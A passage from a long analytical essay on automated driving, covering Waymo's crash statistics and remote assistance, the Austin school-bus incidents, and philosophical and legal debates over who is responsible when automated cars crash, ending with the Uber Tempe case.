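The highest plausible death rate, r, can be taken as the one that gives a 5% chance of no deaths in n miles. At that rate, rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per mile, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The American death rate in 2013, a common yardstick for this calculation, was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet does better, it would have to drive this far without a death:

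3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Banks and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 million miles for 99% confidence. When they wrote, no automated vehicle had driven that far unassisted.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles should not be put into the formula, although the total looks almost large enough. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, because it says it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference, so nobody should assume there were none. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, and it counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes, including crashes that other drivers cause.

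The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer test. In the areas they studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars were in none over 50 million miles. At the human rate, the expected number was only 1.1, so a fleet no safer than people would have had none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

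The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. Waymo keeps changing its software and combines results from all versions. A new version could be safer than the old one or have a new fault, so evidence from earlier miles only partly applies to it.

Other evidence makes a large reduction in deaths likely. A fleet that has about 3 serious crashes when 58 would be normal probably causes fewer deaths too, unless those few crashes are unusually deadly. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and their value depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

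### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars have no driver, but they can ask a person for help. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) describes how this remote assistance works. Markey, an American senator, sent 14 questions to each of seven companies in February 2026. A typical request goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something it can't get past or isn't sure about, such as a closed lane or a bus that may be loading children.
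2. It stops or waits if it can, and sends a question with pictures from its cameras.
3. An agent looks at the pictures and works out what is happening.
4. The agent answers the question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests what to do.
5. The answer travels back to the car, which takes an average of 0.15 seconds from Waymo's American offices and 0.25 seconds from overseas.
6. The software compares the answer with what its sensors detect and may reject it.
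7. The car drives on or keeps waiting.

If the car loses contact with remote staff or the communication delay becomes too long, it often has to stop itself safely, usually at the side of the road. Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

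All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help, but Waymo's staffing gives a rough idea of the possible range. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer about 8,400 requests an hour, or just under three per car. The real number must be lower if requests take that long, but it could be higher if most take only a few seconds.

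Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but that depends on what the help is for. A car that stops safely and requests help is still at Level 4 if it can also stay safe when nobody responds. It could even be safer than a car that requests help less often because its software is overconfident. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote programme follows the industry's best practices. But the public can't tell how much the remote staff contribute to the driving record, because the crash statistics cover the cars and the staff together.

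About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence but not an American one, and Markey found no other company with a similar policy. Traffic rules do differ between countries, as he says, but a company can teach the relevant rules without requiring a licence. He also cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, but this concern applies less to Waymo, whose staff don't steer. When a car is parked, a quarter of a second matters far less than the time the agent spends thinking. Delay matters more at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

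### The school bus in Austin

A case in Austin, Texas, shows how remote help can make a car less safe. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

A school bus had stopped on a wide, undivided street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way in clear daylight was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

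The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the Waymo car waited, another car passed the bus. The agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The car correctly stopped when the human drivers around it did not, then drove on because a person gave it the wrong answer. Markey's report raises the question of whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated pictures. Neither seems likely to be the main cause, since Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and the signal from Michigan is faster than the one from overseas. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered "No".

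All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Software can do this when it has its own evidence, such as an object that the sensors detect in the car's path. The safeguard is weakest when the car needs a fact that only the agent can supply. The Waymo car requested help because its software was uncertain about the signals, so it had no reliable way to check the agent's answer.

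A designer could still make the car harder to persuade. Suppose that the car is 90% sure the signals are on and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. These figures are invented. If the agent says "No", the odds that the signals are on become:

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09, or a probability of about 8%

An 8% chance of driving illegally past children is too high when the alternative is to wait a minute. If a second agent independently gave the same answer, the probability would fall to about 0.1%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller. A "Yes" needs no such check, because it only keeps the car waiting.

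The January case was one of a series. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. But Austin's school district reported another pass on 14 January, and the NTSB is also investigating one on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman concludes that the recall did not fully fix the problem. He expects the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

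The crash rates above would not include these events, because the cars passed school buses without hitting anyone. Human drivers pass school buses too, as five of the six vehicles in Austin did, but each driver's mistake is separate. When one company's software or procedure is wrong, every car in the fleet may repeat the mistake until the company corrects it.

### When a stopped car is in the way

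Stopping and waiting protects the car's occupants, but it can harm people who need the road. Centrum.cz reports that an empty Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin shortly after 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026. The ambulance was on its way to a shooting in which three people died and 15 were injured, and it had to take another route. A police officer then drove the Waymo to a garage. Between 2:10 and 2:30, firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars obstructing emergency routes nearby.

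The account doesn't link the detour to anyone's death or injury, and human drivers block ambulances too. But a police officer can wave a human driver aside or shout through the window. San Francisco had recorded cases of driverless cars obstructing firefighters before California's current rules took effect in July 2026. Those rules require a company to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and, if officials close an area, to get its cars out within two minutes. Who pays the traffic fine is a separate legal matter.

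These rules will be hardest to meet when many cars need help at once. If a large emergency caused 600 of Waymo's cars to need an agent at the same moment, for 30 seconds each, 70 agents would take more than four minutes to help them all. Staffing that works on an ordinary night may therefore be too small for a large emergency, unless the software can move the cars out of the way without an agent's help.

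### Is remote help just supervision again?

Remote assistance avoids the main weakness of Level 2, which is that a person must stay alert while nothing happens. An agent responsible for 43 cars does not watch any of them continuously, and looks when a request arrives. She also has more time than a Level 3 driver, because a stationary car can wait 30 seconds for an answer, while a car at 130 km/h would cover more than a kilometre in that time.

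Other parts of the supervision problem remain. The agent hasn't seen what led up to the scene, like Bainbridge's operator who takes over a plant without getting a feel for the process. She knows only what the cameras show, and the wording of the question may draw her attention to the wrong thing. After hundreds of easy requests, she may also answer too quickly. Researchers could measure this by testing agents with recorded scenes whose right answers they already know, but Waymo has not even told Markey how often agents intervene.

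Remote staff also can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't detect. If the software misreads a bus's lights as off, nothing prompts it to request help. A Level 2 driver might catch that mistake, though the evidence from Autopilot suggests she would often miss it. A driverless car's software has to make such mistakes so rarely that nobody needs to catch them, and the injury figures suggest that Waymo's software meets that standard on city streets.

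Remote help is therefore safer than roadside supervision only if the car can wait somewhere safe. On a freeway without a shoulder, waiting may be dangerous, and a slow or wrong answer would matter more. Markey points out the companies' plan for lost contact also assumes the car can get off the road without guidance. If it can't, the remote agent has to rescue it, and the system is no longer at Level 4.

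### Cars that people own

A taxi company can keep its cars on suitable roads, clean their sensors, and take every car out of service if it discovers a fault. The owner of a private car expects to drive it anywhere and may ignore a warning about a dirty camera. In their review of work up to 2024, Dong and colleagues found no privately owned vehicle licensed to drive itself at Level 4 or 5.

Remote help would also be harder to provide. At Waymo's ratio, a million cars in use at once would need about 23,000 agents on duty. Private cars spend most of the day parked, so a million of them would usually need far fewer agents, but demand would peak at rush hour or when bad weather affected a whole region. Somebody would have to keep paying for the service as the cars aged, perhaps after the manufacturer had stopped selling them.

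The hardest problem comes when the car reaches the limit of its operating conditions. Suppose the woman falls asleep in a Level 4 car and snow begins to fall 100 km into her 150 km trip. The car leaves the motorway and parks at a service area, as its designers intended. She is safe and hasn't had to take the wheel at 10 seconds' notice. She can wake up properly, look at the weather and decide what to do.

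But she is still 50 km from home. If the car has no steering wheel, or if she cannot drive, she has to wait for the snow to clear or find another way to get home. Otherwise, she may drive the rest of the way herself, in weather the manufacturer considered too difficult for the car and after months of letting it do most of her driving.

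## Who is morally responsible when driving is shared or handed over

A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting is to blame because she controlled the car and knew that texting was dangerous. When software does the steering, the person in the car has less control and may not know that anything is wrong, and the people who designed the software are not there. One premise of the argument for full automation is that it is unfair to blame people for supervising badly. That is true of some failures but not all, and excusing the driver does not settle who is responsible for the crash instead.

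### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually blame someone for harm only if she had control over what happened and knew what she was doing. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) adds that she must have been able to decide freely between suitable alternatives. An earlier choice can also make someone blameworthy. For example, a drunk driver who is unable to brake in time is still to blame because he drank before driving.

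The driver of a Level 2 car can steer or brake at any time, and the maker tells her to keep watching. If she watches a film instead, she is to blame for that choice, even if she looks up too late to avoid a crash. The drivers in Victor's test-track experiment who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle are harder to blame. They could have avoided it, but they expected the car to do so. A driver whose mind wanders after an uneventful hour falls between these two cases. Although she didn't choose to daydream, she switched the system on, and how much that choice counts against her depends on whether she knew how the system would affect her attention.

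A Level 3 user does nothing wrong by reading while the car drives itself, because the system is designed to allow it. Her duty begins with the takeover request. If she has gone to sleep and doesn't respond, she has broken the conditions for looking away from the road. If she grabs the wheel at once and crashes because she hasn't yet understood the scene, blaming her seems harsh, since she did roughly what the takeover request required.

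The passenger in a driverless taxi chose a destination and knows that cars sometimes crash. The same is true of a passenger in a taxi with a human driver, and nobody blames that passenger for the driver's mistakes.

The maker has no control at the moment of the crash, but it chose the sensors, the operating conditions, the warnings and the product's name. A driver can learn little from her own trips about how often the system fails, while a maker with data from a million cars can measure the rate. It can be at fault for selling the cars even if it can't predict which one will fail next.

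### When a duty to intervene is unfair

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked whether the law could fairly require the user of a highly automated car to watch the road and step in. They assumed the car was already safer than the average driver.

They saw a case for such a duty. If automation cut accidents by 15% and watchful users could cut deaths by another 15%, users would seem obliged to watch. But they doubted that users could do it. The mistakes of a good automated car are hard to foresee, and a nervous user might cause a crash by overriding a car that was doing nothing wrong. They also doubted that users could stay attentive. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million km between 2005 and 2009, so a safer car might have one every 2 million km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would then have to stay alert for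 an average of 133 years before an injury accident.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that if people typically cannot prevent these crashes, blaming them is a kind of defamation. When a state convicts a user, it tells the public that her inattention killed someone. If she never had a real chance to prevent the death, that statement is false, and people have a moral right not to be falsely condemned by the state.

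The argument depends on what people can do, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that a duty to intervene is legitimate as long as it reduces accidents. In today's Level 2 cars it surely does, since nobody claims that these cars could drive safely unsupervised. But a duty can be worth imposing on everyone even if it would be unfair to condemn each person who fails. A driver can reasonably be expected to put her phone away and look at the road. If she does that and still crashes, she has done her duty, because she can't be expected to catch every mistake the car makes.

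How much blame the drivers in the Autopilot investigation deserve depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. NHTSA asked what an attentive driver could have seen, and by that standard the driver had a chance to act in most of the frontal crashes it could time. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask what people typically manage, and a typical person who has supervised a reliable machine for weeks is not an attentive driver. Some of the drivers may have been watching films, so it would be odd to excuse them all, but it would also be unfair to judge them all as if staying attentive were easy.

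### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system and the company behind it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to drivers whose abilities no longer match the responsibility they carry.

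*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes how two companies took different positions on responsibility after crashes in 2016. When a Google test car collided with a bus in Mountain View, California, Google admitted, "We clearly bear some responsibility". Three months later, a man died when his Tesla, with Autopilot on, hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but it also promised to make the sensors better at spotting moving objects in strong sunlight.

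The cases differ in their circumstances as well as in the companies' attitudes. Google was testing its own car, so it had no customer to blame. After the Tesla crash, a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad, Levine and colleagues report in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* that investigators later found no evidence for this.

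Awad and colleagues ran five studies to find out whether people generally blame the person more than the machine. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In the main versions, the car had a primary driver and a secondary driver meant to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Sometimes the primary driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. In other versions, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian.

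The averages below come from the second study, which had 779 American participants. They appear in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper. They combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility, both out of 100, for crashes in which nobody swerved to avoid the pedestrian.

| Who was driving | Rating of the person | Rating of the car or its maker |
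|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person, with the machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with the person supervising | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Participants blamed a person supervising the machine almost as much as a person driving alone, although the two jobs are very different. The person's blame rating fell sharply only when she had no part in the driving. Participants also blamed the machine about 16 points less when someone was supervising it, even though it made the same mistake.

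Even then, participants gave passengers some blame. Awad and colleagues suggest that passengers may seem to accept some responsibility by getting in. But participants also gave 36 points to the maker of an ordinary car whose driver failed to swerve, so they may simply have given some blame to anyone the researchers asked about.

People sometimes blamed the machine more than the person. When the machine was the backup and wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, it received a blame score of 78 and the person received 24. A carmaker whose system overrules a driver by mistake can therefore expect most of the blame.

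The size of the bias is less certain than its direction. When both had made a mistake, participants rated the person about 17 points above the machine in each of the first two studies. The difference was about 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers and that regulators may have to compensate. The 2.6-point difference only weakly supports that fear, though a real jury would hear far more about both parties than these participants did.

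These stories didn't specify whether the person had a realistic chance of correcting the car. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether having that chance would change people's judgement. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read about a driver called Robyn whose car had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then met a situation it could not handle and prompted Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed.

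Of the five versions of Robyn, one paid full attention, one spent a few seconds looking for a podcast, and one spent a few minutes reading the news. The minds of the other two drifted to dinner or to holiday plans, so they were not responsible for choosing a distraction.

Participants understood that a distracted Robyn knew less about the situation and was less able to prevent the crash, but her distraction made no significant difference to how responsible they held her. Whether she had chosen to do something else or had daydreamed also made no significant difference. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for Robyn.

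Beckers and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the outcome. This is too simple as a general rule, because it would excuse drunk drivers. Many participants gave a better reason for blaming Robyn: she had agreed to supervise the car when she chose to use it. That reason is fairly strong in the version where she read the news, but much weaker in the one where she drifted off, unless she knew that supervising tends to make people drift off and could have done something about it.

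Participants may not have known how badly people supervise automated cars either, since the researchers didn't tell them. Their median age was 25, and 201 of the 250 recruits had never or rarely driven a partly automated car. The descriptions may also have blurred one comparison, because the longer daydream lasted only "a few seconds", according to the paper's summary. The study shows that people can recognise that a driver had little chance and still blame her, but not that they would do so after learning why she had little chance.

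The Delft simulator study suggests that drivers may judge themselves in the same way.

### The responsibility gap

If the driver is not to blame, perhaps somebody else is. Matthias argued that with some machines there may be nobody.

His argument starts from ordinary products. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down her house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user knows from the instructions, written or implied, what the product will do, and so has control over it. By using it as specified, she accepts responsibility for the results.

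A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog. It discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop and could not have predicted that it would, and the parents only switched it on. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, so there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

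Failing to predict exactly what a machine will do is not always an excuse, though. Nyholm points out that someone who uses a dangerous device controlled by a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does, because she knew she couldn't predict it. A carmaker likewise knows its software will sometimes make mistakes that nobody foresaw. It can test for them, restrict where the car drives and watch for early signs of trouble. Unlike the robot dog, which changed its behaviour in the family's home, a car may have software that changes only when the maker sends an update. Matthias's argument is also weaker for such a car, because the maker can test each version before anyone uses it.

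Learning is not the only cause of gaps, and blame is not the only thing that can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds. In driving, they might look like this:

- **Culpability gap.** A car causes an avoidable crash, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it, so nobody deserves the blame.
- **Moral accountability gap.** A driver can't tell an injured cyclist why her car swerved, because she doesn't understand it herself.
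- **Public accountability gap.** A transport agency can't explain to citizens why it let a fleet onto the roads, because its decision relied on a private company's software and data.
- **Active responsibility gap.** The people who design or use a car don't realise that preventing a certain harm is their job, or they lack the ability or motivation to do it.

The active responsibility gap arises before the crash, so closing it can prevent the harm and may do the most good. The other gaps matter too. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and that victims become less likely to receive compensation. The gaps also need different remedies. Software that can explain its decisions would help the driver explain the crash to the cyclist, but it would not alone make anyone culpable. A new liability law could ensure the cyclist is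 compensated even if nobody understands what went wrong.

### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin separate the duty to pay from guilt. Anyone who uses a car exposes other people to some risk, even if the car drives itself and she can't influence it. She has done nothing blameworthy, but it is fair for her to help pay for the harm this kind of travel causes.

The user whose car crashes could pay the cost of an accident, or all users could share it. Suppose automated cars cause one injury accident every 2 million km, and each costs €40,000 in compensation. A person who travels 15,000 km a year has a 0.75% chance each year of being in a car that causes one. If she had to pay alone, she would pay nothing in most years and €40,000 in a year when her car caused an accident. If all users shared the cost, she would pay €300 every year. The average cost is the same under both schemes,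 but under the first, who pays depends on luck.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject the first scheme because the unlucky user did nothing that the others didn't do. People ordinarily give luck some weight, judging a careless driver much more harshly if a child runs into the road and dies than if the road happens to be empty. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this practice but made an exception for a driver who is entirely without fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because everyone who uses a car knowingly puts others at some risk. If the slightest fault made luck matter enormously, even the most careful driver would be gravely guilty after an accident, which is absurd. They therefore favour a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance.

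They would also limit the manufacturer's liability, so that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop companies from developing cars that save lives. The limit would not protect a company that knowingly sells a dangerous car because fixing it would cost too much, as they say happened with the Ford Pinto. A flat charge per kilometre has a similar weakness, since it gives a manufacturer no reason to improve, but an insurer could correct this by charging more for models that crash more often.

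The case for limiting liability depends on the lives automated cars would save, but Patrick Lin pointed out that the cars might also kill people who would otherwise have lived. If they cut American road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 a year, for example, they might do it by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others. That looks like sacrificing some people for others. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that nobody knows beforehand who the 4,000 will be. If the cars lower everyone's risk, they are in everyone's interest, including that of the people who later die, just as seat belts are. This answer fails if some identifiable group faces a higher risk than before. A fleet that was safer for most people but worse at stopping for school buses might put children at greater risk, so we can't tell from an average crash rate whether the fleet treats everyone fairly.

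John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want to punish somebody for harm done by a robot, but nobody is a fitting target. Nyholm expects that many people would find a tax or insurance scheme a poor substitute for punishment. He may be right, but wanting to punish somebody does not make anybody guilty. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment.

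### The car as a junior partner

Nyholm thinks people see responsibility gaps too readily because they imagine the car acting alone. An automated car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but people choose its destination, write its rules, watch how it performs and change it when they are dissatisfied. It also can't discuss its reasons or accept criticism as a responsible adult can. He concludes that the car works in a collaboration that people lead.

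He compares it with an adult and a child who rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible. With a car, too, the difficulty is to find out which people are responsible and for what. Nyholm suggests asking:

- Who is supervising the car?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
- Whose preferences does its driving style follow?
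- Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road?
- Who understands, at least broadly, how it works?

For a driverless taxi, the answer to nearly every question is the company. A passenger may be able to end the trip, but she knows little about the car and doesn't decide how it drives. For a private Level 2 car, the answers are split between the driver, who supervises and can take over, and the maker, which decides how the car drives, understands it better and may collect data from the whole fleet. Nyholm admits that it is hard to divide responsibility between an owner and a company that keeps updating her car, and he does not try to settle the question.

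He finds it sensible to hold a person responsible when she supervises a car and would take over if necessary, as Tesla says its customers must. But he is too quick to assume that she can do the job. A nominal supervisor who typically can't supervise has much less control than the adult in the bank. The comparison is also misleading about guilt, because the adult intends the robbery and nobody intends the crash. Being in charge of a collaboration is a good reason to have to answer for it, but a person is culpable only if she is also at fault in some further way, such as ignoring a known danger.

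### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who are engineers, philosophers and psychologists in Delft, address the problem through the car's design. They want people and institutions to remain ultimately in control of automated driving, and so responsible for it, even when nobody is steering. Their theory of meaningful human control sets two conditions for such control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. These range from a passenger's wish to turn left to a government's aim of reducing deaths. The team orders them by how close they are to what the car is doing at that moment. A car that stops for a school bus is tracking a reason that lawmakers and parents share, even if its passenger is in a hurry. The car in Austin tracked this reason when it stopped, but no longer did so once it acted on the wrong answer.

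The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that she may be morally responsible for what it does. A car could behave well even if nobody met this condition, but when it eventually failed, nobody could fairly be held responsible.

Level 2 cars often do badly on tracing. In a discussion with members of the team, 11 Dutch driving examiners said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand their cars' assistance features. The examiners also didn't want monitoring to be a key task for drivers, since learning it would take extensive training and personal qualities that not everyone has.

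The team uses a table with four rows to make tracing easier to assess. In each row, assessors score each person on a six-point scale and take the highest score. The running score is the lowest of these highest scores so far. The scores here are invented.

| | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the car | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Is involved in its operation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
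| Understands the system | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Understands her moral responsibility | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The car's score of 4 is too high. The driver knows she is responsible but doesn't understand the system, while the engineer understands the system but doesn't think she is responsible for what it does. Neither scores above 2 in both of the last two rows, so nobody properly meets the tracing condition. The car still gets a 4 because the table uses the best score in each row, no matter whose it is. The team describes the table as a compressed version that users can refine, and one refinement would be to require the same person to score well in both rows.

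The theory also doesn't determine whose reasons should count or how much responsibility each person has. It is more useful for finding a weakness before a car goes on sale than for deciding whom to blame after a crash.

### Many employees, each of whom did little

Full automation takes the person in the car out of the moral crumple zone. She no longer has a duty she can't perform, and in the second study by Awad and colleagues she received less than half as much blame as a supervisor did. Responsibility moves to a company, which has far more control over how the cars behave.

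But inside the company, it may be hard to find anyone who is to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and corporations created such gaps in responsibility long before machine learning, and that automated driving adds more parties. A carmaker may buy its digital systems from one company and its machine learning from another, use data from thousands of drivers, and follow the standards of a public agency.

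The Austin school bus case shows how many people can contribute to one mistake. A remote agent wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals, but someone else had worded the question, another person may have chosen which pictures to send, and others had decided that one answer was enough to let the car proceed. Each of these choices may have been reasonable given what that person knew. The agent is now the person closest to the failure and could take the driver's former place in the crumple zone.

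Sometimes it is unclear who is responsible, but a careful investigation would find somebody at fault. This is different from a case where nobody is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be divided into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Good records of who decided what, and why, could solve the problem if it is only a lack of knowledge, but they won't identify anyone at fault if each person acted reasonably.

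This is a weak argument for keeping a supervisor in the car. The company that makes a Level 2 system has just as many employees, so its customers face the problem of many hands as well as the moral crumple zone. Responsibility is clearer when a person drives with the machine as backup. She has control and knows it, so the ordinary conditions for blame apply to most crashes. They become difficult to apply again when the car wrongly overrules her.

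### Accepting responsibility in advance

A company can promise in advance to take responsibility for whatever its cars do while they drive themselves. The basis for this is already in Matthias's account of ordinary machines, in which an operator accepts responsibility by putting a machine to use. A driverless taxi company that both designs the driving system and runs the fleet can't easily blame a separate designer or operator. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose a related remedy for medical software, "shared responsibilization", in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*.

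Such a promise could commit the company to compensate victims without making them prove which employee erred, investigate every serious crash, and correct any fault it finds in every car. It could also name a senior manager with the authority to stop the fleet. She would know in advance that preventing harm was her job, which helps to close the active responsibility gap. If she also understood the system well enough, she would meet the tracing condition. Whether a court would enforce the promise is a separate question.

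Promising to take responsibility for harm doesn't make someone guilty of causing it. A mother who offers to pay for a window her child broke takes responsibility for the damage, but she didn't break the window. Similarly, a company that took every reasonable precaution may owe an injured cyclist money, an explanation and a safer car, even if nobody there deserves punishment. People who think justice requires a culprit will feel that something is missing, but ordinary driving also produces accidents without one, such as when a child runs out from behind a parked car in front of a careful driver.

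The greater danger is that a company will treat the promise as a business cost. If correcting a fault would cost €50 million and the expected claims come to €20 million, it may prefer to pay the claims. Paying the victims promptly would not excuse the company, because it would know about the danger and be able to remove it, which are the usual conditions for blame.

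## How laws and courts assign responsibility

When a company has made no promise about its cars, or disputes what it promised, the law determines who is responsible for a crash. There is rarely a single answer, because lawyers apply separate tests for punishment, compensation, insurance and traffic fines.

| Matter | What decides it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | A prosecutor proves beyond reasonable doubt that a person or company committed an offence | Prison, probation or a fine |
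| Damages | The injured person shows that someone was probably negligent or sold a defective product | Compensation, which several parties may share |
| Insurance | A policy or a statute determines who pays first | Payment by an insurer, which may recover the money from others |
| Traffic penalties | The police or a camera record a violation, even if nobody is hurt | A fine or penalty points, normally for the driver |

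Suppose a Level 2 car misreads a red light and hits a cyclist while its driver is watching the road. The police may fine the driver, because the law treats her as the one driving. A prosecutor may decide that reacting a second too late isn't a serious crime. Her insurer pays the cyclist, then tries to recover part of the money from the carmaker by arguing that the software was defective.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

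On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber wanted to build a driverless taxi, but it had put a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to step in when the software made a mistake. Her job was therefore much like that of a driver using a Level 2 system.

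NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the last few seconds before the crash. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres ahead, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2019), and relied on the safety driver instead. Vasquez looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

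Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because their office had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to Jones Day (2019). They passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She thought the video of the collision probably gave an inaccurate picture of events and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen that night.

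The case then went back to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in* (2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash would happen eventually.

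The NTSB doesn't decide legal liability, but its findings gave some support to both sides. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The other factors it cited were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona supervised the testing too loosely.

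Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family, while only its employee faced criminal charges. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and companies often settle to avoid a trial. But the case shows how easily a company can pay for a crash without any of its managers facing punishment.

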